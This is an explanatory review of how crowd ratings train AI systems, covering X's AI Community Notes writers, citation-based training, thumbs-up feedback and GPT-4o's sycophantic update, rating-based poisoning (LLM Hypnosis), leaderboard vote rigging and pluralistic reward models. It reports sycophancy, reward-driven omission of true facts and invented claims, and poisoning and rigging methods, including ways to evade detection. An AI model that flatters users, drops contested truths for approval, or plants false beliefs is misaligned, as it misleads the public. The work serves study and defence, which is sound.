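Suppose a post claims that a video shows election workers adding fake ballots. The video is from a training exercise, and a hand recount has since confirmed the election result. A model evaluates three notes. The first says only that the video shows a training exercise. The second adds that a recount confirmed the result, which many people in one camp refuse to believe. The third leaves out the recount and adds an invented apology from the election office, which both camps like.

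As in the earlier example of two camps, the intercept is the average of the camps' approval rates minus 0.2, ignoring the penalty on intercepts.

| Note | Approval in camp 1 | Approval in camp 2 | Expected intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training exercise only | 75% | 75% | 0.55 |
| With the recount (true) | 90% | 40% | 0.45 |
| With the apology (invented) | 80% | 80% | 0.60 |

All three notes would pass X's threshold of 0.40, so the display rule alone would not push the model to leave out the recount. But the reward keeps rising with a note's score past the threshold. If the model was equally likely to write either of the two accurate notes before training, and β (the strength of the penalty for departing from the starting model) is 0.02, it ends up 148 times as likely to write the one without the recount as the one with it. It is even more likely to write the note with the invented apology.

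The model drops a contested sentence only when it loses more approval in one camp than it gains in the other. Here the recount gains 15 points in camp 1 and loses 35 in camp 2. If it lost only 10 points in camp 2, the intercept would be 0.575, and the model would keep the recount.

A developer could reduce the problem by giving the same reward to every note expected to pass, so the two accurate notes would be rewarded equally. However, because predictions are uncertain, the model could still learn to write notes that score well above the threshold. The invented apology would also still receive a reward unless something checked the facts.

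### X's AI note writers

X admitted the first AI note writer in September 2025. Developers connect their own programs to X, and X sends these programs posts that users have asked to have checked. X labels the resulting notes as AI-generated, and contributors rate them like any other notes.

Early on, Columbia Journalism Review reported that eight AI accounts were writing 5–10% of the notes visible each day. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* found that AI accounts wrote 7.4% of all notes, and 13.9% of those displayed, from September 2025 to March 2026.

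In June 2026, a system called the Community Writer wrote 41% of all notes and 52% of those displayed. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who built it as part of the Community Notes team, describe it in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. DiResta (2026) writes in *X handed fact-checking to the crowd. Then it became the crowd* that the public did not know until the paper appeared that X itself ran the accounts behind most displayed notes. In September, X's six accounts wrote 55% of the displayed notes and over 90% of all notes by AI writers.

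The Community Writer combines models trained on community reception with models that only follow written instructions.

| Component | Job | Use of community reception |
|---|---|---|
| CN Grok | Writes notes | Trained on Community Notes data |
| Grok 4.20 | Writes notes | Instructions only |
| ClaimOpinion | Picks each writer's best draft | Trained on note status and raters' tags |
| Helpfulness Rejector | Discards drafts unlikely to be displayed | Trained on Community Notes data |
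| Recent Context Rejector | Discards drafts that repeat recent mistakes | Instructions plus 200 recent notes and their outcomes |
| Screenshot Rejector | Checks sources against the post's images and video | Instructions only |
| Notable Post Model | Chooses posts | Trained on which posts received a displayed note |
| Deletion Model | Withdraws notes that are doing badly | Trained on early ratings and later status |

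Of the systems in use, CN Grok is the closest to the RLCF proposal. Miller and colleagues write that its training uses information about what people previously found helpful, but it is not clear whether the reward was an expected note intercept. Outside developers would struggle to build an equivalent, because X forbids them to train foundation models on its content.

Miller and colleagues could test whether the training makes CN Grok avoid contested facts. When CN Grok and Grok 4.20 both produce notes that pass all the checks, the system submits CN Grok's note, and on a random 10% of posts it may also submit Grok 4.20's. Researchers could search these pairs for true statements that appear only in Grok 4.20's notes. They would need to allow for other differences, such as Grok 4.20's longer instructions. The checks may also have already removed many contested notes from both models.

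### Drafts that raters never see

From 2 to 29 June 2026, the Community Writer drafted notes for about 240,000 posts, counting a post again when the system retried or revised its note. It submitted notes for about 40,000 of them, and X displayed notes on about 3,600. Software therefore discarded about five-sixths of the drafts before any contributor could rate them.

Many of those drafts probably deserved to be discarded, for example because the source didn't support the claim. But the Helpfulness Rejector discards drafts that contributors seem unlikely to approve. If it predicts well, it will discard accurate notes that one camp would reject. If such a note were submitted to X, it would appear in the public data as "needs more ratings", but outside researchers can't count notes that the system discards before submission.

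The Notable Post Model can rule out a note even earlier by skipping the post. The largest supply of posts contained 73.4% of the posts on which X displayed a human-written note. The model passed only 17% of that supply to the writers, and this selection contained 55.8% of the posts with displayed notes. It therefore skipped about a quarter of the posts in the supply that merited a note by X's own standard. The model reads the post's text, so it could learn that notes about Gaza or immigration rarely get displayed. A breakdown of the skipped posts by subject would show whether it has learned this.

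After submission, the Deletion Model checks a note's ratings every 60 seconds. It can withdraw a note after three ratings if it predicts with very high confidence that the note will fail, and otherwise after five. This saves contributors' time, but a note that gets poor early ratings may be withdrawn before it can recover. Organised raters who arrive early might be able to get a note withdrawn with very few votes, although the model accounts for raters' viewpoints.

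Withdrawn notes also influence later ones. The Recent Context Rejector receives the 100 most recent successes and the 100 most recent failures, and withdrawn notes count as failures. If the Deletion Model wrongly withdraws an accurate note, the rejector may then reject similar drafts. Its instructions limit this risk by allowing it to reject only drafts that match a specific pattern in past failures.

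AI writers that have never been trained on ratings also have a reason to avoid contested subjects. X sets each writer's daily limit by its hit rate:

hit rate = (helpful notes − "not helpful" notes) / all notes counted

A bot with a hit rate of 10% can write 50 notes a day, and one with a rate of 20% can write 500. The calculation leaves out notes that have no final status and fewer than ten ratings, but an accurate note counts as a miss if 100 people have rated it and one camp has blocked it. At the publication rates that Andreou and Sirivianos found, and ignoring notes rated "not helpful", a bot could write 500 notes a day about scams but fewer than 50 about immigration.

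Still, there is a good case for the system. Miller and colleagues report that AI writers have helped raise the number of displayed notes by 86%. On 42% of the posts with a displayed note, no person had proposed one. The Community Writer produced 52% of displayed notes using only 22% of contributors' ratings.

AI writers still write notes on politics, and R Street Institute found that X displayed 15.8% of them, compared with 5.7% of political notes by humans. AI writers may be better at wording political notes, or they may choose easier claims. R Street Institute also reports that, among notes with a final verdict, 88.8% of AI notes were rated helpful, against 68.5% of human notes. This measure omits notes that one side blocked, so it doesn't measure how accurate but contested notes from either group fare.

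### A field test of AI notes

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, tested an AI writer that had not been trained on ratings. Grok searched for evidence, and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, decided whether to write a note and drafted it. But they filtered the drafts with ClaimOpinion, so past ratings still influenced which notes they submitted. Between November 2025 and January 2026, the writer published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, which they compared with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings.

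A simple comparison favours people, since X displayed 18.0% of the human notes and 13.1% of the AI notes. But AI writers could see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so their notes usually came later and received fewer ratings. Li and Bakker therefore concentrated on individual ratings, scored from 0 to 1 as in X's formula. Their statistical model, which allows for differences between raters and between notes, gives these averages:

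| Raters' viewpoint | Human notes | AI notes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.754 | 0.849 | +0.095 |
| Neutral | 0.785 | 0.883 | +0.098 |
| Right | 0.726 | 0.738 | +0.012 |

Li and Bakker conclude that AI notes did better across the political spectrum. The averages support this, but the advantage among right-leaning raters is small enough to be due to chance. When the model uses each rater's exact position on the viewpoint scale, the advantage disappears at about +0.55, and raters further to the right prefer human notes.

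They also recalculated the note intercepts using only people who had rated every note on a post. AI notes scored slightly higher on average (0.21 against 0.18). When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on one post, 71% of the comparisons were ties, and the AI note got the higher rating in 54% of the rest.

The reasons raters gave suggest that they preferred the AI notes for their sources and tone. They ticked "good sources" more often for AI notes than for human ones (58% versus 51%) and "argumentative or biased" less often (15% versus 22%). Among critical ratings, they marked AI notes as incorrect about as often as human ones (24.0% versus 22.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance). They were much more likely to call an AI note unnecessary, often because the AI writer had taken a joke or an opinion literally.

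These tags are raters' opinions, and Li and Bakker did not check the notes' accuracy. Still, they found that people can prefer one set of notes without thinking it contains fewer errors. A model trained on those ratings would learn mostly about tone and sourcing. It might also learn to avoid sources that one camp distrusts. The AI notes cited Reuters nearly five times as often as the human notes did, and they impressed right-leaning raters least. This doesn't show that Reuters was the cause, but a model trained for higher scores could easily start citing other sources, whether or not they were as reliable.

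### Which suggestions change a note

In February 2026, X introduced Collaborative Notes. Grok drafts a note, contributors rate it and can suggest changes in their own words, and Grok may then write a new version using that feedback. Contributors can therefore affect a note without anyone retraining the model.

For *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) collected all 19,146 note versions written by early May, along with 211,850 ratings and suggestions. They used a language model to sort 10,458 written suggestions by purpose and judge whether the next version adopted them.

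| Purpose | Share of suggestions | Adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Criticise a source | 7.3% | 37.7% |
| Edit the wording or format | 4.1% | 31.3% |
| Object to the use of AI | 4.8% | 4.0% |
| Express a moral or personal judgement | 6.7% | 1.2% |

The most common suggestions disputed a claim (40.1%), followed by comments on whether the post needed a note (21.4%) and requests for more context (15.7%). De and colleagues found that Grok adopted factual corrections and added context relatively often, and that it was more likely to adopt suggestions that readers could verify. This is encouraging for accurate minority views, because one person with a good source can change a note without winning a vote.

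The new version still has to win approval, though, and good evidence didn't clearly help. De and colleagues examined 285 revisions that had adopted at least one suggestion. Disputing a claim raised the note intercept by 0.085 on average, and editing the wording or format raised it by almost as much (0.081). Neither criticising a source nor making a verifiable suggestion had a clear effect. If a developer used these gains as a reward, training would reinforce tidier wording about as strongly as corrected claims. With only 285 revisions, however, the study could have missed a moderate benefit from better sources.

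X displayed only 1.8% of collaborative notes, compared with 14.1% of other AI notes and 9.0% of human ones. The main problem seems to be a shortage of raters, since half of the collaborative notes had five or fewer raters. The people who rated them were also more politically divided than other raters. Only 41% of those who rated the first version of a note rated the second, so each new version had to persuade a largely different group. About three-quarters of the posts with collaborative notes had no other proposed note, so these posts may also have been harder cases.

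### Accurate notes that nobody approves

*I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes a bot that writes fact-checking notes on claims about American elections. Several models choose posts, draft notes and check each other's work, and DiResta approves each note before submission. Evidence is hard to find because many state and local government websites block automated visitors, so the bot often has to wait for a journalist or fact-checker to publish what an election official has already announced.

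DiResta found that raters may not approve a note even when its wording is accurate and neutral and its evidence is good. AI writers wrote some of the corrections about the Los Angeles vote count that X never displayed. A better AI writer can clarify a vague note or replace a weak source, but it can't satisfy raters who reject the fact itself.

Training could make such failures harder to see. DiResta could find the correct notes about Los Angeles only because people and bots had submitted them. A model that had learned to predict that such notes would be rejected might not have submitted them. Researchers would then have found fewer hidden notes and might have concluded that the problem on X was smaller.

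More AI writers have not solved the problem of election rumours. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports that 93.1% of the false claims about the midterm elections identified by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, had no displayed note. The figure doesn't separate posts that had an accurate note waiting for approval from posts that had none.

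### Citations as votes on research

In a separate project, *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) also use the name RLCF, but for training on citations, which they treat as the scientific community's verdict on a paper. They trained one model, Scientific Judge, to predict which of two papers has more citations, and another, Scientific Thinker, to propose research ideas that Scientific Judge would favour.

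They started with 2.1 million papers published through 2024 on arXiv, a site where researchers share papers. Older papers have had longer to collect citations, and some fields cite more than others, so they paired papers from the same subfield and a similar period. They kept a pair only if

higher count − lower count ≥ 8

and

(higher count − lower count) / higher count ≥ 0.3

This produced 720,341 pairs, 83% of them in physics. The Judge receives both papers' titles, abstracts and publication dates, writes out its reasoning, and predicts which paper has more citations. It generates eight answers for each pair, and each answer earns a reward of 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. Training then makes answers with rewards above the average of the eight more likely.

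The researchers counted an answer as correct only if the model chose the same paper when they swapped the order. The largest Qwen3 model they trained, with 30 billion parameters, improved from 69.7% to 82.7%. GPT-5.4 Thinking, a larger OpenAI model without this training, scored 81.6%. The trained model also reached 83.1% on papers from 2025, which were not in the training data. It did less well on biology papers from another site, improving from 65.0% to 70.6%.

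The Judge's input leaves out authors' names, so it doesn't simply favour papers by famous authors. When Tong and colleagues compared papers linked to the same computer scientist, or papers on very similar topics, training still improved the Qwen3 models by 8 to 12 percentage points.

During training, the Thinker is given a highly cited paper and proposes several follow-up ideas. The Judge compares every idea with every other, and each idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. Three other language models then compared the trained Thinker's ideas with those of the same model before training. A majority of them preferred the trained version's ideas 81.5% of the time.

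Much of that gain didn't depend on citations. When Tong and colleagues used a judge without citation training as the reward model, the Thinker still won 73.0% of the time, so citation training added about 8.5 percentage points. Nobody carried out the ideas, so it is unknown whether they would have worked.

### How correct but neglected papers are scored

Citations don't measure correctness. Researchers sometimes cite a paper in order to criticise it, and a sound result in an unfashionable area may receive few citations. The pairing rule also doesn't require approval from opposing groups, whereas Community Notes does. If a larger school of thought mostly cites its own work, its papers will win pairings against those of a smaller school in the same subfield.

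Suppose a correct paper and a flawed one appeared in the same subfield at about the same time:

| Citations of the correct paper | Citations of the flawed paper | What the training data record |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11 | Nothing, because the gap is below 8 |
| 4 | 12 | The flawed paper is better |
| 30 | 40 | Nothing, because the gap is only 25% |
| 30 | 45 | The flawed paper is better |

The preferred paper in each pair must have at least eight more citations than the other, so a paper with seven or fewer can enter the training data only as the less preferred one, however good it is.

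The trained Judge could still rate some overlooked papers highly. If a paper was overlooked because its author was unknown, its abstract may resemble those of successful papers, and the Judge might rate it above a paper with more citations. Such neglect is fairly random, so it should mostly add noise to the training data. Neglect of a whole approach is more damaging, because the same topics and terms keep appearing in the less-cited papers. The Judge would learn to give that approach low ratings, and the Thinker would learn not to propose it. The Judge can't correct this by checking the evidence, because it is given only the abstract.

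Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some papers receive few citations at first and become influential later, and they suggest modelling how citations change over time. This could help with work that researchers eventually recognise, but not with correct work that stays neglected.

Tong and colleagues did not test whether the papers were correct. Besides citations, they tested the Judge against reviewers' scores for a machine-learning conference, where it reached 88.5%, and against a measure of online attention, where it reached 86.3%. The reviewers' scores are better evidence of quality, because reviewers are supposed to assess the work itself. However, the researchers removed the half of the papers on which reviewers disagreed most from that test, then kept only those with the highest and lowest scores. This left out many of the papers where an accurate minority of reviewers might have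 disagreed with the rest.

A direct test could use studies that others have since tried to replicate. Researchers would have the Judge compare a rarely cited study that replicated with a highly cited one that did not, and count how often it chose the first. They could also train a Judge using only citations made by 2010, then see how it scored older papers that became influential later.

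## Thumbs up and down from chatbot users

Usually only one person sees a chatbot's answer, so if that person clicks thumbs up, nobody from an opposing camp can click thumbs down. Rating is also optional, and most people probably don't rate answers, so the ratings come from users who felt strongly enough to click.

A thumbs up or down rates one answer rather than comparing it with another. Developers can train a classifier to predict which answers will get a thumbs up. They can also use a method such as Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which trains a language model directly on approved and disapproved answers.

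People who already know a rumour is false have little reason to ask a chatbot about it, so many of the ratings on a correction may come from people who believed the rumour. The correction can get bad ratings even if most of the public would agree with it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the company could see something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, and the rollback took about 24 hours.

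OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement). It called this an early assessment and gave no results for a version trained without the thumbs signal, so it is unclear how much of the sycophancy that signal caused.

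User feedback also influenced the decision to release the update. In a trial with a small number of users, the update looked good on measures that included thumbs, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process and went with the users' reactions. If users reward flattery in training, they will probably reward it in a trial too, so the trial was poorly suited to detecting it.

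OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests and let behaviour problems block a release even when user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to offer some users an optional early version. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That change should help when bad advice causes trouble that the user notices, but it won't help when the user never finds out that the chatbot confirmed a false belief.

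### How a correction can lose without a campaign

Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot to confirm the same mistaken belief. The chatbot corrects half of them and agrees with the other half. Then 2% of the satisfied users click thumbs up, and 6% of the dissatisfied users click thumbs down.

| | Correction | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 300 of 500 | 450 of 500 |
| Thumbs up | 6 | 9 |
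| Thumbs down | 12 | 3 |
| Positive share of ratings | 33% | 75% |

Most people who received the correction were satisfied with it, but two-thirds of its ratings were negative. A model that predicts these ratings exactly would score agreement 1.79 higher than the correction (ln(9/3) − ln(6/12)).

The result then depends on how the developer combines this score with other rewards. Suppose the main reward favours the correction by 1 point, and the developer gives the thumbs a weight of w and the main reward a weight of 1 − w. The correction's lead is

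lead = (1 − w) × 1 − w × 1.79

If the two answers were equally likely before training and the penalty strength β is 0.1, the earlier formula gives these odds:

| Weight on thumbs | Correction's lead | Odds after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 22,000 to 1 for the correction |
| 20% | 0.44 | 83 to 1 for the correction |
| 40% | −0.12 | 3 to 1 for agreement |
| 50% | −0.40 | 52 to 1 for agreement |

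The result reverses at a weight of about 36%. The numbers are only an illustration, because OpenAI's statements don't give its weights. But they show how adding thumbs ratings, which OpenAI describes as "often useful", could reverse a model's behaviour on some questions.

### Meta's more limited use of thumbs

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta built models to predict five user reactions, including thumbs up, thumbs down and whether the person would continue the conversation within ten minutes. These signals remained noisy even after extensive filtering, so Meta took its main reward from trained annotators and used only two of the five models, thumbs-up and continuation, which helped select training examples.

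Before training, Meta also removes many prompts that closely resemble others and limits any one character to 3% of the conversations. It does this to increase variety, but removing near-duplicates should also make it harder for one persistent user to fill the training data with a single claim.

Even so, a measure of how deeply people engaged with the characters fell by 2.9% after one version was released. A reward model trained on data from public users had preferred that version's answers to the previous version's 70.7% of the time, while one trained on internal conversations had preferred them only 43.7% of the time. Nie and colleagues concluded that they had trained too hard on the reward model, and they now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning. Because their goal was engagement, they would still have counted a character as a success if it kept people chatting by agreeing with false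 claims.

### False claims from a single user's feedback

A single user might also plant a claim deliberately. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLM Hypnosis*, a study from MIT and IBM Research. They simulated a user who could influence the training only by writing prompts and rating the answers. They mainly used Zephyr-7B-beta, a small open model, and checked their results on another small model, Qwen 2.5-7B. In the standard test, 200 of the 2,000 training records came from the malicious user and the rest from a public preference dataset, which stood in for everyone else's feedback.

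After training, they asked the model questions without the malicious prompts. Some questions offered a choice between a sound answer and a false or insecure one, and others were open-ended.

| What the user promoted | Chosen before training | Chosen after training | Open-ended answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invented African animal, the "wag" | 5% | 65% | Little or no effect |
| False financial news, such as a 9% fall in the S&P 500 | 34% | 80.7% | Little or no effect |
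| Code that skips a security check | Not reported | 53% | 60% |

The model's general knowledge, measured with a short standard test, hardly changed, so a developer who checked only that would not notice the damage.

The open-ended results matter most, because people rarely give a chatbot two options to choose from. In those results, the attack worked well only for insecure code, which the model already knew how to write. In a preliminary test where 5,000 of the 10,000 records were malicious, false claims appeared in only 16% of open-ended answers. The effect was also much weaker with DPO, which trains on pairs. The paper reports 11% for multiple-choice questions and 5% for open-ended ones, although it describes these results as comparable to the KTO results.

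The most worrying result is that the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time when 100 malicious records were mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the ordinary feedback did little to counteract the false claim because it was about other subjects. On Reddit, other users can downvote a comment that a brigade has promoted, but here nobody else had rated answers on the same subject.

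If 100 ratings can teach a model a false claim on a neglected subject, 100 ratings from an honest expert might teach it a true one. Hillel and colleagues did not test this.

Unlike commercial training, their experiment used small models and a simulated user, and the developer trained directly on unfiltered ratings. Even 100 records in 10,000 is a far larger share than one person could contribute to ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users at the time of the GPT-4o update. Hillel and colleagues argue that the number of malicious records matters more than their share, but they tested this only up to 10,000 ordinary records. They also acknowledge that commercial systems may have safeguards they could not examine. The study shows that a model can learn false claims from ratings, as well as a tone of voice, but it is weak evidence that one user could cause this in a major chatbot.

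### Votes needed to move a chatbot ranking

Research on public chatbot rankings gives better estimates of how many false votes it takes to change a result. On Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, a user writes a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The site turns these votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry formula.

The simulations in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) used about 1.7 million real votes. The attacker could usually recognise the target model from its answers and voted only when that model appeared.

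| Change in rank | False votes | Prompts submitted |
|---|---|---|
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

Most of the prompts were wasted because the target model rarely appeared. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a more efficient approach that also uses votes between two other models, since these affect the target's rank too. This approach could improve a model's position with only hundreds of new votes.

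*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) used a smaller set of about 100,000 votes. Fewer than 2,000 false votes were enough to raise many models by two or three places. The number of false votes needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset, so a similar gain on LMArena's main text ranking, which has more than 5 million votes, might take about 100,000 false votes.

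None of these researchers tampered with the live site, and in early 2025 its operators knew of no attempts to do so. Some rankings are fragile even without cheating. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (2025) reports that removing 0.003% of votes can change the order at the top.

Honest votes can distort a ranking too. When Fleisig and colleagues added up to 10,000 votes on Hungarian prompts, copied from real users, one model rose from 33rd to 18th because it was relatively good at Hungarian. A filter for dishonest votes would not catch this. They suggest grouping prompts, such as by language, and giving each group equal weight. This keeps every vote and gives small language communities more influence, but it could also make a small group's results easier to rig.

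### Would the defences discard sincere dissent?

A cap on each account's activity is the defence least likely to single out unpopular opinions, because it applies whichever way people vote. Simulations in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* put the cost of attacking an unprotected ranking at about $440. The paper recommends requiring a login and capping each user's activity, perhaps at the median for ordinary users. That cap would restrict the more active half of ordinary users, which could easily include an expert who often corrects a chatbot. People may also vote differently if they have to identify themselves.

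Anomaly detection is riskier for dissenters. The version in the same paper assumes that honest users have similar preferences, and flags anyone whose votes would have less than a 1% chance of coming from a typical user. If 70% of users prefer the same answer in each of four comparisons, the chance of a typical user siding with the other 30% all four times is 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. The test would therefore flag someone who sincerely preferred the minority answer in all four.

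Someone rigging the votes can avoid detection more easily than an honest dissenter can, by voting normally some of the time. In Min and colleagues' simulations, a rigger who voted normally about 20% of the time reduced the detection rate to 20% and lost less than 15% of the gain in rank.

Min and colleagues also tried deleting individual votes against a strong favourite. Their strictest filter discards a new vote if the losing model had more than a 70% chance of winning, based on past results. If 75% of voters prefer A and 25% prefer B, it deletes every vote for B, leaving a unanimous record. The two best rigging methods still raised the target model by six and seven places under this setting, compared with ten and nine under the most lenient one. A developer who used this filter on preference data would lose many sincere minority votes and still keep much of the rigging.

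Another filter keeps only examples that several annotators agree on. Nie and colleagues had three people label each pair of chatbot answers, then trained one reward model on the unanimous pairs and another on all pairs, using one randomly chosen label per pair. On unanimous test pairs, the first model was 70.9% accurate and the second 71.0%, so discarding the disputed pairs brought no clear benefit. The researchers caution that factual questions may need stricter agreement among annotators than questions about engagement.

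*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) proposes looking for sudden surges of praise for behaviour that would normally trigger a safety refusal. This check wouldn't flag steady disagreement from a few users, but it could flag a sincere surge, for example after a news event. The developer could read the answers before deciding whether to discard the ratings.

A developer can also limit how far any feedback moves the model. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) calculates an upper limit on the harm from an attacker who watches the training and adapts to it, then chooses settings that balance this limit against ordinary performance. Its simplest example is a program that estimates an average by moving a fixed fraction of the way towards each new value. If the estimate is 0 and the new value is 10, a fraction of 0.1 moves the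 estimate to 1, and a fraction of 0.01 moves it to 0.1. The smaller fraction reduces the effect of a false value and an accurate but unusual one equally. The guarantees cover only averages and simple classifiers so far.

Checking feedback against verified answers should protect accurate dissent best, but verified answers are scarce, and using another language model as the judge is a poor substitute. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, collected 1,000 real cases in which a user had objected to a chatbot's answer. Google's Gemini 3 Flash fixed the problem in 89% of cases when given the objection and 70% without it. In the cases where only the answer written with the objection fixed the problem, a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, preferred that answer 34% of the time.

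A language model had also decided which answers were fixed, and it agreed only weakly with human checkers on these real conversations. Agreement was much better in a second test, where the researchers had inserted errors into good answers. The judge still did poorly there, preferring the corrected version 54.6% of the time. In a related test, Gemini 3 Flash judged a smaller model's answers. It chose the corrected version 87.7% of the time on questions where it could fix the error unaided, and 72.2% of the time where it had needed the user's help.

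An automated judge is therefore more likely to reject a user's correction when the model doesn't already know the answer. For some questions, a developer can instead check the correction by running the code or looking up the official result.

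## Reward models that keep disagreement instead of averaging it

Filtering votes risks discarding sincere dissent, so some researchers keep all the votes and change what the reward model learns from them. They can include each voter's community as an input to the reward model, train it to predict a range of scores, choose whose judgement counts, or train the language model to better serve the group it serves worst.

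To compare these methods, suppose 70% of voters value answer A at 1 and answer B at 0, and the other 30% value B at 1 and A at 0. Everyone values a third answer, C, at 0.6. The average values are 0.7 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.6 for C, so a developer who maximises the average picks A.

Votes record which answer people preferred, not how much they valued it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that an ordinary reward model trained on enough comparisons of random pairs ranks answers exactly as a Borda count would, by their average win rate against the others. A wins 70% of its comparisons, C 50% and B 30%, so A comes first again. It would still come first if everyone valued C at 0.9, because the comparisons would have the same results.

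Borda count also gives voters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the smaller group made up 40% of voters, its members could pretend to prefer C to B. C would then win 70% of its comparisons and A only 60%, so the group would get an answer it values at 0.6 instead of one it values at 0.

### Telling the model which community voted

*ComPO* (Kumar, Park and colleagues, 2024) puts the name of the subreddit in front of each question during training, so the model learns which answers that subreddit's users prefer. Ordinary DPO learns only which answers Reddit users prefer overall. When the model is in use, the developer adds the name of the community whose preferences it should follow.

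They trained Llama 2 7B on 1.37 million preference pairs from 187 subreddits. They used SHP's rule on posting times and kept only pairs where one score was at least twice the other. They then used GPT-4 to predict which of two answers would get more upvotes in a given subreddit.

| Topic | ComPO's answer beat ordinary DPO's | ComPO with a random subreddit's name beat ComPO with the right one |
|---|---|---|
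| History | 62.3% | 43.8% |
| Politics | 59.7% | 41.2% |
| Finance | 56.7% | 47.8% |
| Science | 55.6% | 44.2% |
| Gender and sexuality | 55.0% | 46.1% |

People also compared ComPO's answers with ordinary DPO's for eight subreddits. They chose ComPO's 46.5% of the time and DPO's 37.1%, and called the rest ties. The gap was largest for r/Conservative (50.6% against 27.6%). But these people were also guessing what a community would upvote, and 42% of them were new to the subreddit they judged.

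ComPO can preserve a view that is unpopular on Reddit as a whole but popular in one subreddit. It doesn't preserve the views of people who disagree with their own subreddit, because it treats each subreddit as having a single set of preferences. Kumar and colleagues warn that this could reinforce echo chambers. If the two groups in the example used separate subreddits, the model would give A to the larger group and B to the smaller one, so if B were true, only the people who already believed it would see it.

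In *PrefPalette*, Li, Sclar and colleagues (2025) try to explain why communities vote differently. Their reward model learns how much each community values 19 attributes of a comment, such as humour, politeness and respect for tradition. Across 45 subreddits, it predicted which of two comments had more net votes 84.9% of the time. An ordinary reward model was right 80.9% of the time, or 83.7% with information about timing, so timing helped more than the 19 attributes. PrefPalette's accuracy fell to 69.3% when it was trained on comments from 2022 and tested on comments from January 2023. Factual correctness is not one of the attributes, and Li and colleagues caution that upvotes may show only what is locally popular.

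### Predicting a range of scores

An ordinary reward model can give the same middling score to an answer that divides people and one that everybody finds mediocre. Distributional preference learning separates the two by predicting a range of scores for each answer. In one version, the range is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives way to

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μA − μB) / √(σA² + σB²))

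Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. If A's mean is 1 point higher and both standard deviations are 0.5, people prefer A 92% of the time. If both standard deviations are 2, people prefer A only 64% of the time. Under this model, a close vote can therefore reflect disagreement as well as similar quality.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's preference dataset. Some of its labels show which answer was more helpful and others show which was less harmful, but the model was given no information about which kind each label was. When the model was trained on only one kind, the answers' text explained 89% or 77% of the variation in predicted scores, depending on the kind. When it was trained on both, the text explained 53%, which suggests that the method had detected the conflict between the two kinds of label.

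They then ranked each answer by the 1st percentile of its predicted scores, which penalises answers that some annotators would strongly object to. On prompts designed to trick chatbots, an ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer 25.1% of the time. The best model using the cautious ranking did so 13.4% of the time, but it was less accurate at judging helpfulness (66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model).

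This caution works against accurate minority views. If the model recovered the values in the example, B's score would fall from an average of 0.3 to a 1st percentile of 0, and C's would stay at 0.6. A developer might do better to have someone check answers that have a wide range of scores.

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues preserve disagreement between annotators by training several reward models, without having to sort the annotators into groups. They train each new reward model on the errors that remain, until the share of models preferring an answer roughly matches the share of annotators who prefer it. The developer then trains a separate language model with each reward model, so an answer with 30% support can remain available after the final stage of training.

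On four datasets, combinations of two to four reward models often matched the annotators' splits better than any single model that only picks winners could. This is a fairly weak comparison, because an ordinary reward model's scores can already preserve a 70–30 split. The paper also shows how to remove reward models that disagree with the population unusually often. This would exclude extreme views, but could also exclude a model that had learned from the few annotators who knew the subject.

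### Choosing whose judgement counts

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the developer decide who should have influence. The system predicts how each annotator would rate a comment, using the comment's text, the annotator's past ratings and the groups the annotator belongs to. The developer specifies a jury, for example six women and six men. The system draws many juries that fit the description, averages the predicted ratings within each, and takes the median of those averages.

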